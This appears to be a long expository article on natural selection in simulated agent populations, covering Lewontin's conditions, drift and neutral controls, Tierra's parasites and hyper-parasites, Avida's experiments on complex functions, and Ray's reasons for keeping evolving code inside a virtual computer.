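# Survival pressure and natural selection in simulated agent populations

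## What makes a simulated population subject to natural selection?

A simulated agent population is a group of programs that share an artificial world and compete for a scarce resource, such as computing time, memory, food or money. The simulation deletes programs that run out of the resource or that others crowd out. These worlds are part of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in order to study them. *Creativity in Evolution* lists a 1957 model by Barricelli among the early examples. Modern work on them begins around 1990 with Tierra, where self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Avida, its best-known successor, came later, as did Sugarscape, whose agents gather food on a grid and starve when they run out. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to put large language models into similar worlds.

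Simulated populations often consist of digital organisms or language-model agents. A digital organism is a program that copies itself, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. A language-model agent is a program whose actions a large language model chooses after reading a text description of the agent's situation. With either kind, a researcher can study how an agent behaves when it may be removed, or how a population changes over many rounds of removal and copying. Natural selection can explain only the changes in the population, and it requires more than the removal of agents.

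### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual conditions for natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compares several versions and works mainly with one from 1980. In that version, the members of a population must differ in some trait (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and the variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differences in fitness). Lewontin's better-known 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring in this generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals have.

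Programs can inherit traits through code, numerical parameters, or a system prompt, which is the standing text instruction that a language model receives before its task. Selection works the same way in each case. In a hypothetical world with room for a hundred programs, fifty copy themselves by a short routine and fifty by a long one, and the short routine produces two copies in the time the long one produces one. Two thirds of the population use the short routine after one generation, and four fifths use it after two.

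If all hundred agents used the short routine, there would be no variation, and births and deaths would leave the population's makeup unchanged. If a coin toss set each newborn's routine, there would be no heredity. Short-routine parents would still leave twice as many offspring, but about half of those offspring would use the long routine, so every generation would start again from about fifty-fifty. If variation and heredity were both present but a lottery decided which agents copied and which died, the share using each routine would drift up and down with no consistent direction.

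Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, produced all three failures in a single system, Echo. In this world, designed by John Holland, agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters that they carry, give up resources as a "metabolic tax", and copy themselves once they have gathered enough resources. The team measured adaptation by counting how long each distinct string, or genotype, persisted and comparing this with the result expected from random births and deaths. With the mutation rate at or near zero, Echo held one genotype at a time and nothing adapted. With the rate near its maximum, almost every child differed from its parent, so a useful string had no chance to affect the population. Random births and deaths also gave no adaptation, by construction, because they were the baseline for the measure.

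Another result from Echo is more relevant to scarcity. When agents seldom interacted and the tax was very low, the population did not adapt, even at moderate mutation rates. It did adapt at intermediate mutation rates when interactions were frequent and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4. Variation and heredity were present in both cases, but the first seems to have had too little pressure to make one string's prospects differ from another's.

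### How fast a variant spreads

If variant A makes up a share p of the population and has fitness wA, and everything else has fitness wB, A's share in the next generation is

p' = p·wA / (p·wA + (1 − p)·wB)

The numerator is the number of copies that A leaves, and the denominator is the number that the whole population leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls formulas of this kind type recursions, because each generation's output is the next one's input. This one is the simplest. It assumes that copying is free of errors and that the population is large enough for chance to average out.

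If A has a 10% advantage (wA = 1.1, wB = 1) and starts at 1% of the population, one generation brings it to 1.099%, too small a change to notice. Later generations are easiest to calculate from the odds, p/(1 − p), because the rule multiplies them by wA/wB every generation. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even when 1.1 to the power n equals 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. At generation 24, A still has only 9% of the population. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 48 generations. An experimenter can therefore miss a strong advantage entirely if the run is short.

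When programs copy themselves at different speeds, "fitness" in this rule should be measured as copies per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so A takes over.

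### Explicit and implicit fitness

Simulations differ in where the fitness values wA and wB come from. The International Society for Artificial Life calls fitness explicit when the designer sets it, for instance by scoring each program on a problem and copying programs according to their scores. Fitness is implicit when the rules specify only how individuals come to reproduce, and an observer can measure it afterwards by counting offspring. The society classifies Avida's fitness as implicit.

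The argument for implicit selection is that it can produce results the designer didn't foresee. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the main account of Tierra, Ray argues that a simulator which selects and copies by its own criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, whereas creatures that copy themselves will find ways to exploit one another and with them "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". The designer's choices still affect which creatures succeed. In Tierra, giving every program an equal slice of processor time favours short programs, and changing how the slice grows with length can reverse this.

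*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed case. It removes language-model agents that go bankrupt, but picks the parents of their replacements from a ranking by profit. The paper likens its design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

### Drift and the neutral control

Because real populations are finite, the shares of different variants change by chance even when none has an advantage, a process called drift. If two equally fit variants each make up half of a population of twenty agents, and the parents of the next generation are drawn at random, each variant's share will typically change by about 11 percentage points in one generation. With two thousand agents, the typical change is about one point. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a condition in which chance alone decided which of twenty agents were removed and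 which became parents. After 25 rounds, only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages were left on average, and someone who saw only the family tree might have concluded that the surviving lineages had an advantage.

Drift also eliminates good variants. In the standard model that Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. In a population of 100, a single newcomer with a 10% advantage takes over about nine times in a hundred and otherwise dies out. A newcomer with no advantage takes over once in a hundred. The 48 generations worked out above apply to a variant that has already survived the early steps, when it is most likely to die out.

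Copying can mislead as well. If errors tend to push a trait in one direction, the trait will move without any selection: this is mutation bias. An identity known as the Price equation separates the two effects. It splits the change in a trait's average into two terms:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + Ew(Δz)

Here z is an individual's value of the trait and w is its fitness relative to the average. The first term is the association between having more of the trait and leaving more copies. The second is the average difference between parent and copy, weighted by the number of copies. Godfrey-Smith tabulates an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. The wealthy leave more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable, but some children end up poorer than their parents. The first term is +0.11 and the second is −0.11, so the population does not change, even though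 Lewontin's conditions all hold. If the signs were reversed, the average value of a trait could stay the same while selection worked against it.

Experiments therefore need a neutral control, a second set of runs that keeps copying and mutation but chooses at random which agents are removed and which become parents. Chance still changes each variant's share of the population, and mutation bias still shows, but the first term averages zero. Any change in the main runs beyond what the control produces is evidence of selection. Bedau and colleagues built an especially strict control for Echo, called a "neutral shadow". It repeats every birth and death of the original run at the same moment, with the same mutation rate, but picks at random which agent reproduces or dies. The shadow often contained more genotypes than Echo did, because selection wasn't preserving well-adapted genotypes at the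 expense of the rest. A large number of genotypes is therefore poor evidence of selection.

The control measures mutation bias only in an unselected population, and the bias may run in a different direction at the trait values that selection produces. The control also can't identify the trait responsible, because a useless trait becomes more common whenever its bearers happen to share a useful one. Godfrey-Smith addresses this problem by speaking of selection on a trait only where differences in that trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. To test whether they did, an experimenter has to change the trait and measure the effect on reproduction.

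### Three ways to remove an agent

Simulations also differ in what gets an agent deleted, and this affects which traits can pay.

In Tierra, a routine called the reaper starts to delete programs only once memory is about 80% full. It takes them from the head of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back and programs that make errors move forward, so the order of deletion depends on a program's age and on how cleanly it runs compared with the others.

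Other simulations have no separate process for removing agents, because newborns replace existing ones. In Avida, a newborn can take over a nearby cell and destroy its occupant. If the choice of cell doesn't depend on how well the occupant was doing, doing well offers no protection, and a lineage's only defence is to copy itself before another agent's offspring replaces it. Selection then works almost entirely through the speed of reproduction.

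Under a third rule, an agent is removed when its reserve runs out. Each agent holds a stock of energy, food or money, uses some of it for upkeep, and disappears when none is left, regardless of whether there is room or other agents are nearby. Sugarscape and the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues both use this rule. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) presents a model of the same family, in which survival and reproduction depend on how well agents find a periodically replenished resource and on their internal metabolism. The number of agents fluctuates in that model, whereas Tierra's memory stays roughly 80% full once the reaper has started. If nothing refills the population from outside, it can die out. A large reserve helps an agent survive a shortage, an advantage that savings need not provide under the other two rules.

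### Death without heredity

These rules amount to natural selection only if there is also copying. Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with a case called "Culling", in which a disease kills type B at a higher rate than type A and nobody reproduces. The shares of A and B change because of a difference between the types, but Lewontin's 1980 conditions are not met because there are no offspring. Godfrey-Smith concludes that culling is part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it. He grants that the border is unclear, because when generations overlap, there is no definite minimum period over which a change counts as evolution by natural selection.

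Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection requires heredity. Earnshaw-Whyte (2012), in *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness*, argues that it does not. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "focused" use, which covers only the sorting of variants, from a "capacious" use, which covers the full cycle of variation, sorting and inheritance. In the focused sense, a plague in a population that never reproduces may count as selection. The capacious sense is the one that matters for claims about what evolves, because only repeated full cycles can build up new traits.

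A simulation in which agents die but cannot copy themselves does not reliably show which type would spread if they could. Suppose that in every round a cautious agent has a 5% chance of dying and a 5% chance of leaving a copy, while a bold one has a 15% chance of dying and a 25% chance of leaving a copy. If the two types start in equal numbers and copying is switched off, about 60% of the cautious agents and 20% of the bold ones are alive after ten rounds, so three quarters of the survivors are cautious. If copying is switched on and the death rates stay the same, the cautious type holds its numbers while the bold type grows by 10% a round. After ten rounds the bold type makes up 72% of the population, and its share is still growing.

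If all the language-model agents in a simulation run on the same model with the same prompt, and the simulation deletes those whose energy reaches zero without copying the survivors, natural selection can't act on them because there is no inherited variation. Such an experiment can show whether the model hoards, shares, attacks or gives up when its energy runs low, but those dispositions come from its training. To learn whether scarcity would make any of them more common, an experimenter has to let the survivors make copies of themselves with heritable differences.

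## What evolved in Tierra, where programs competed for memory and processor time?

Tierra is a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built to find out whether programs that copy themselves with errors would evolve. Ray had studied tropical rain forests for fifteen years before turning to computers. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls describing the plan in 1989 to researchers in New Mexico who were founding the field of artificial life. Most of them were sceptical, because a random change to machine code nearly always breaks the program. Ray first ran the system on the night of 3 January 1990, and he says parasitic programs dominated it before the night was over.

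### The simulated computer

Tierra's programs share one block of memory that Ray calls the soup, which holds 60,000 instructions in most runs. In the analogy with biology, memory corresponds to space and processor time to energy. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains how the design makes programs less likely to break when they mutate.

Tierra's programs are written in a very small language. Each instruction is five bits long, which allows 32 instructions, and flipping any bit turns one valid instruction into another. Most machine languages also put numbers inside their instructions, which multiplies the possibilities. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has only ten operations in some versions, but Ray counts about 100 billion distinct instructions once the numbers are included. Tierran instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to make its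 own. To get a 4, it sets a register (a small store inside the processor) to zero, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the bits left twice.

The other part is how a program refers to a place in memory. Ordinary code uses a numerical address, which becomes wrong if anything moves. Tierran code uses a template, a short pattern made from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. When a program executes a jump followed by 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and execution continues from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which interact when their shapes fit together. If the system finds no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and counts as an error.

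Each organism in Tierra has its own block of memory and can claim a second block for its offspring. No other organism can write to these blocks, but any organism can read and run the code in them, and most of what evolved depended on this.

Every run starts with one hand-written organism of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. It finds the templates that mark its beginning (1111) and end (1110), subtracts one address from the other to get its size, and claims a block of memory of that size for a daughter. It then calls its copy routine, labelled with the template 1100, which copies the program one instruction at a time. A final instruction, "divide", gives the daughter its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Ray wrote the ancestor to test the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself.

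A routine called the slicer lets each organism in turn execute a certain number of instructions. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one in every 12 to 31 daughters of 80 instructions has a copying error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup, at a background rate of about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. This can damage organisms that are already running, so none could live forever even if nothing deleted it. Some instructions also misfire occasionally. For example, an increment may add two or nothing.

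After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms and their unfinished daughters fill 80% of the soup, and the reaper starts deleting organisms from its queue. Organisms move closer to deletion as they age and make errors, though an error has no effect if the organism ahead has made more. An organism moves back a place when it successfully executes either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. At first, most organisms copy themselves only once before they die.

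Organisms in Tierra don't starve. They receive processor time every turn and can't save it, so they have no private reserve that could run out. Hoarding therefore can't evolve, but fast copying, error-free execution and the use of other organisms' code can. In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) lists "No Competition for Matter or Energy" among the problems with Tierra-like models. In Taylor's own system, Cosmos, organisms collect and store energy tokens.

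### How one flipped bit produces a parasite

The label of the ancestor's copy routine occupies instructions 40 to 43 and reads 1100. If a mutation changes instruction 42 from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1110, the pattern that marks the end of an organism. An organism with this mutation searches for its end and finds the false marker 35 instructions too early. It calculates its size as 45 instructions, allocates a block of that size for its daughter and copies only instructions 0 to 44, so the daughter has the instruction that calls the copy routine but lacks the routine itself.

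When the daughter makes the call, the system searches for the pattern 1100. It doesn't find the pattern in the daughter's own code, so it continues into the surrounding memory. If an organism with an intact copy routine is close enough, the daughter's processor runs that routine. The routine uses the processor's registers to get the address and size of the code to copy. The daughter has already put its own address and size there, so the routine produces another 45-instruction organism, which Ray calls a parasite.

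The parasite harms its host only by competing with it for space, with the advantage of having less to copy. It takes no code or processor time from the host. According to Ray, the ancestor uses ten steps to copy each instruction, so a parasite that omits 35 instructions should need about 350 fewer steps than the ancestor's 813. If every organism gets the same amount of processor time, the parasite can copy itself roughly 75% faster than its host. Parasites typically appear within the first few million steps of a run.

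Parasites don't take over, however. To isolate their relationship with hosts, Ray ran the two together with mutation switched off. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy routine within reach. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, followed by the parasites. The two populations rose and fell in Lotka-Volterra cycles, the pattern produced by the standard predator-prey equations. The previous section's rule for how a variant spreads treated fitness as constant, but a parasite's fitness falls as parasites become more common.

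### Immune hosts, hyper-parasites and cheaters

In some runs, hosts of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods, and parasites kept appearing but did not become established. Ray tested one of these hosts by placing a parasite between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. In the same test with the ancestor, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. Some parasites of 51 instructions later overcame the immunity. Ray tested fifteen of them against the immune host, and only one persisted. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reports that parasites can evade the immunity by measuring themselves again before each copy. This suggests that the immune hosts' code somehow disrupts the size and location held in the parasite's registers.

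Other hosts gained from being parasitised. Ray calls them hyper-parasites, and the one he describes in detail has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite calls its copy routine, the routine copies the parasite once, then jumps into the host's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The parasite's processor, now running the host's code, measures the host again and stores the result in its own registers. From then on, it makes copies of the host. The hyper-parasite can also reproduce without parasites, but each one it meets provides extra processor time. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

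Their success left a soup full of close relatives, in which organisms appeared that could reproduce only in groups. One of these has 61 instructions. To measure itself again, it jumps to a template at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism sits just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution runs off the end of the neighbour and into the start of the organism that jumped. Without such a neighbour, the program fails.

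Ray calls these organisms social and attributes their rise partly to the close relationship between neighbours. Their advantage seems to be their size. They are 24% smaller than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three instructions instead of four. Three instructions allow only eight different templates, but the organisms can use some of them for two purposes because they catch one another's jumps. Neighbours appear to lose nothing by helping, since the organism that jumps uses its own processor time, so the relationship is closer to mutual dependence than to sacrifice.

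Organisms of only 27 instructions, which Ray calls cheaters, could still exploit this arrangement by lying between two social organisms. When execution passed from one social organism to the other, it went through the cheater's code, which put the cheater's location and size into the registers. Execution then returned to the social organism after the point where it measured itself, so the social organism used its own code and processor time to copy the cheater.

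Ray says that this arms race took about a billion steps. The evidence for selection is code that Ray could read line by line and, for the early stages, direct trials of one genotype against another. This is good evidence of how each form gained an advantage, which a neutral control could not have provided, but weaker evidence of how regularly the sequence occurs. The 1994 paper says only that immunity and the later forms arise in some runs.

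New variants came from parasites as well as from mutation, because parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between organisms. When Ray switched mutation off in a mature soup, evolution continued, so the experiments without evolution also needed a rule that offspring had to match their parents.

### What parasites did to diversity

Ray also tested how parasites affect the variety of their hosts. One soup started with hosts of 20 different sizes and no parasites, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest sizes remained. When Ray started the same community again with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host sizes and the parasite remained after 30 million steps.

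Ray compares the parasite's effect to that of a keystone species, such as a predator that stops the strongest competitor from crowding out the others. The difference between the runs with and without the parasite is large, but Ray describes only one of each, measured at a single time. The parasite may have preserved the weaker hosts or only delayed their loss.

Delay is possible because exclusion in Tierra can be slow. When two sizes competed at a time, hosts of 79 and 80 instructions settled into a stable cycle, while hosts of 93 instructions lasted about six million steps against those of 79. A host of 89 instructions that needed 40% more steps than normal to copy itself disappeared in under a million steps. Its inefficiency mattered more than its length, since it was shorter than the 93-instruction host.

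### How the slicer setting favours small or large genomes

The slicer gives an organism of length L a number of steps proportional to L raised to a power a, which the experimenter chooses. The number of steps needed to make a copy is roughly proportional to L. Dividing one by the other gives

copies per round ∝ L^(a − 1)

If a is 0, every program gets the same number of steps, and one half as long copies itself twice as fast. If a is 1, length doesn't affect copying speed. If a is 1.1, doubling the length makes copying about 7% faster. These figures assume that all the programs are equally efficient.

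With settings that favoured small genomes, Ray saw organisms that could still copy themselves without help shrink from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The smallest needed 146 steps for its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. Runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped shrinking at different sizes, such as 22, 27 and 30 instructions. Settings that favoured large genomes usually led to steady growth up to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. In the neutral setting, genomes stayed in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million steps.

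Ray meant the neutral setting to remove any advantage of size, but one organism gained an advantage by claiming memory it didn't use. Its genome had 36 instructions, yet it claimed space for 72 for each daughter and left half of that space empty. The slicer allotted processor time according to the space claimed, so the organism received twice as much as it would have for its code alone.

Populations can also die out when their genomes grow. Ray describes two communities that died out after long runs, shortly after the dominant organisms had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one of them, the last few organisms able to reproduce had only sterile offspring. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged while the average genome became ten times longer. At one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, about 92% to 97% of daughters with 80 instructions are copied without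 error, compared with only about 37% to 67% of those with 1,000. Ray suggests that the genomes "may simply have 'melted'". Each increase in length may have given an organism an advantage over its neighbours while making the whole population more likely to die out.

Later tests with short genomes support this explanation. Ray compared eight mutation rates under selection for small size. When mutations affected every organism or every second one in each generation, the community often died out. Genomes shrank fastest when mutations affected one organism in four. The mixture of hosts and parasites was richest and lasted longest when they affected one in eight or one in sixteen.

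In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish examined powers between 0.9 and 1 in runs of up to ten billion steps. Powers below 0.9 had led to shorter genomes in earlier experiments. At a power of 1, organisms grew until one filled more than half the memory, which left no room for a daughter and ended the run. The most complex organisms appeared at 0.95 to 0.96, where doubling the length slows copying by only about 3%. Standish calls this a small pilot study and did not test the results for statistical significance.

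### Whether Tierra kept producing anything new

Ray hoped Tierra would produce something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. One run of 2.56 billion steps produced organisms of 1,180 different sizes. But organisms of a new size don't necessarily live in a new way, and critics argued that systems of this kind soon stop producing real novelty.

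In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish (2003) tested this on a neutral run of six billion steps. He measured an organism's complexity by how much of its code affects its behaviour. He first set the organisms from the run against one another in pairs, treating those with the same results as equivalent, and then estimated how many other programs of the same length would behave the same way. A program contains little information, however long it is, if most changes to it don't affect its behaviour.

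Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526 in the first 1.4 billion steps of one run, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor's 80 instructions contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a 397-instruction organism that arose after 3.3 billion steps contained about 34. Most of the added length was junk. Standish notes that the run was not especially long and that complexity might take more time to build up in the junk.

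Ray's best counterexample comes from a run of fifteen billion steps. The organism that claimed twice the memory it needed had also evolved a loop that copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, so it spent less time checking and jumping back. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop", and Ray presents it as an example of evolution producing a more complex algorithm. Standish's result doesn't contradict this, because Ray and Standish mean different things by complexity. A program of 36 instructions can't contain more than 36 instructions' worth of information, however ingenious its loop is. Evolution in Tierra could produce intricate solutions, but the evidence that it could keep adding to them is poor. Even the pilot study's best run, in which one organism reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity, produced only simple organisms after 4.1 billion steps.

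Mark Bedau's group addressed the question by measuring adaptation instead of complexity. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) measured adaptation by persistence, as in the Echo study in the previous section. They found a rising trend in the fossil record but not in Evita, a system similar to Tierra. Evita is an imperfect substitute for Tierra, though, because it allows no parasitism. Its programs can adapt only by copying themselves faster, so progress must end when they reach the maximum speed. Tierra's organisms also had to adapt to one another, which Ray considered the main source of new forms.

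In their study of Echo, Bedau and colleagues classified evolving systems by whether adaptation is absent, continues within bounds or grows without limit. The fossil record fell into the last class, but Echo never did. They suspected that no artificial system of the time would either, but they had not measured Tierra, so their study supports more a general suspicion than a finding about Ray's system.

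Ray responded by making the environment richer. In experiments Ray describes in the 1994 paper, organisms could use several processors at once. The ancestor split the copying between two processors, and its descendants evolved to split it among as many as sixteen, the most the system allowed. Ray then planned a reserve for digital organisms that would run on spare processor time from thousands of computers on the internet. According to Standish, this network version had mixed success. Multicellular organisms stayed multicellular under mutation, but complexity did not grow as Ray's team wanted.

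### Self-copying programs without an ancestor

Every run of Tierra starts with a working replicator, so Tierra can't show how replication begins. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without one, using 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Most of the bytes were not valid instructions. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each joined pair for a limited number of steps and separated the two programs again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, but no rule rewarded copying.

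In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. The number of programs never changes, and there is no reaper. A program disappears when another writes over it, so a replicator spreads by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself. Before the first replicator appears, the soup has plenty of variation but little heredity, so natural selection has almost no effect. Once programs copy themselves, faster or more robust copiers can displace the rest.

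Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, rather than by chance in the initial programs. Replicators arose even without background mutation. In one run, the researchers labelled every byte to trace the first replicator to the round and program in which it formed.

Whether replicators appear depends on the language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, although people can write them by hand. The shortest hand-written ones are much longer than those in the other languages tested, so they may be too long to arise by chance. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes a close parallel with Barricelli's early models, where self-copying structures also arose from local interactions without being designed.

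### Core War with language models

Programs have also evolved in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors run in a shared memory and each wins by making the others crash. Ray had judged the game's language too large to evolve easily, and he thought that warriors could copy themselves but were unlikely ever to evolve.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used large language models to evolve warriors, the programs that compete in the game Core War. Each round trained new warriors against all the earlier ones, so the competition got harder over the run. The warriors became robust against opponents in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

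This only partly answers Ray's doubt, which concerned programs that copy themselves under random mutation. A language model can change a program in ways that make sense as code, and a warrior doesn't have to copy itself to have successors. Its fitness is explicitly defined by match results. The convergence also differs from what Ray saw in Tierra, where parasites, hosts and cheaters survived in different ways. Rewarding every warrior for the same kind of victory may allow less variety.

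### Why Ray kept evolution inside a virtual computer

Ray gave three reasons for not letting programs evolve directly in the machine code of a real computer. The most urgent was that evolution might produce something like a virus or worm, which would be hard to eradicate because its code would keep changing. Organisms written for one kind of machine would also become obsolete when that machine did. Finally, real machine code might be too brittle to evolve at all, which Ray noted could make the other two reasons irrelevant.

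Tierra's organisms are written in a language that only the simulated computer can run. The real computer handles them as data, and Ray compares the danger they pose to that of a text file. The 1994 paper calls the simulated computer "effectively a containment facility".

Later work has weakened the idea that the brittleness of real machine code would provide protection even without a barrier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained self-copying programs from random code in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. The Z80 experiments ran in an emulator, and short replicators in a soup are very different from a worm that can spread between computers. But the results make it harder to assume that real machine code can't support evolution, which strengthens Ray's case for a barrier. That barrier works only as long as the virtual computer has no instruction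 that lets its organisms act on anything outside it, and Tierra's had none.

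## What have controlled experiments in Avida established?

Avida grew out of an attempt to use Tierra for experiments. According to Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, Christoph Adami began in 1992 to give extra processor time to Tierran organisms that solved simple mathematical problems, such as adding two numbers. Some organisms evolved solutions, but Tierra was awkward for controlled work, and in 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to write a new system. Avida lets an experimenter set almost every condition of a run, repeat the run with different random numbers, and trace any organism's ancestors back to the first. Its main results come from comparing sets of populations that differ in a single condition, whereas most of what is known about Tierra comes from Ray's detailed analysis of individual runs.

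### Protected memory, fixed space and paid computation

An Avida world has a fixed number of cells, each holding at most one organism with its own processor and memory. In the default setup, organisms can't read or run one another's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise. To reproduce, an organism extends its memory, copies its program into the new space one instruction at a time, and divides. The copying instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one.

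By default, an organism in Avida dies only when an offspring takes over its cell. On a grid, the offspring takes over its parent's cell or one of the eight around it. In a well-mixed world, it can take over any cell. The experimenter also chooses whether it replaces a random organism or the oldest one within reach. Under random replacement, about half of all organisms die before they produce any offspring. Each organism gets a base amount of processor time, so performing badly slows its copying but doesn't kill it.

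Organisms can gain more processor time by computing. Each organism reads in 32-bit numbers, and if it outputs the correct result of a logic function the experimenter has chosen to reward, Avida multiplies its "merit", which sets the speed of its processor. The new speed takes effect for both parent and offspring when the organism divides. If it took effect at once, a mutant that computed constantly and never divided could take up the whole population's processor time.

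In the usual setup, organisms also receive time in proportion to their length, as in Tierra's neutral slicer setting. An organism's fitness is then

fitness = merit × (genome length / steps needed per offspring)

The designer controls the first factor by deciding which functions earn a reward and how large each reward is. The second depends on the organism's own code. The ancestor in Avida's best-known experiment has 50 instructions and takes 189 steps to produce an offspring, a ratio of 0.26, which mutations can improve. Organisms can compute a function in any way that works, because Avida checks only the output.

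### Complex functions evolved by way of simpler ones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether EQU, the hardest of the nine functions in the standard set, could evolve from an ancestor that only copied itself. EQU compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so organisms have to build every other logic function from it. EQU needs at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions.

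The reward for each function doubled with every nand it needed, from a factor of 2 for the two easiest functions to 32 for EQU. Each population had 3,600 organisms and ran for roughly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's copying speed. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The EQU-only populations produced more genotypes, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference in results, though zero in 50 is still consistent with EQU having a chance of a few per cent of evolving in each run.

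The team also removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, trying all 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations and at least once under every combination, so no single function or pair was necessary. Removing rewards may well make EQU rarer, but the drop from 46% to 34% falls just short of statistical significance.

The simpler functions matter because EQU can reuse their instructions. In the population that the team examined most closely, the first organism to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. Selection had preserved those 22 for their earlier uses, and a single further mutation completed EQU. When the simpler functions earned no reward, selection did not preserve their instructions.

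EQU sometimes evolved through a harmful mutation. In the same population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had knocked out a simpler function and roughly halved its carrier's fitness. Only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism to compute EQU, it could no longer do so. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

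Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps that lead to EQU. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good defence of the claim that complex functions can evolve by way of simpler ones. It doesn't show how often such stages are useful outside Avida, because the researchers chose in advance which functions to reward.

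### Why slow copiers can beat fast ones

An organism that copies itself quickly can still lose to a slower one if most of its copies are defective. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two strains. Strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only one in ten of its mutated offspring can reproduce, compared with one in five of B's. If mutations are rare, A wins. If almost every offspring carries a mutation, B produces twice as many working offspring per copy, which more than makes up for its lower speed.

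A strain's growth rate is its copying speed σ multiplied by the share Q of its offspring that can reproduce. If offspring carry μ new mutations on average, and a fraction α of mutations is fatal, then

growth rate = σQ = σe^(−αμ)

Suppose genotype A replicates 10% faster than genotype B, but 40% of mutations are fatal to A and only 20% to B. The two grow equally fast when 1.1·e^(−0.4μ) = e^(−0.2μ), which gives μ = ln 1.1 / 0.2, or about 0.48 mutations per offspring. Above that rate, B outcompetes A. This effect is called "survival of the flattest" because biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape of possible genomes. A sits on a high, narrow peak where most mutations lead steeply down, and B sits on a lower, flatter one.

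Claus Wilke and four colleagues tested the effect of mutation rate in Avida for *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times as high for one population as for the other. After 1,000 generations, they took the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed and had the strains in each pair compete. Without mutations, the strain from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 50% faster in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two of them. It won every contest at low mutation rates, but the slower strain won every contest at high rates.

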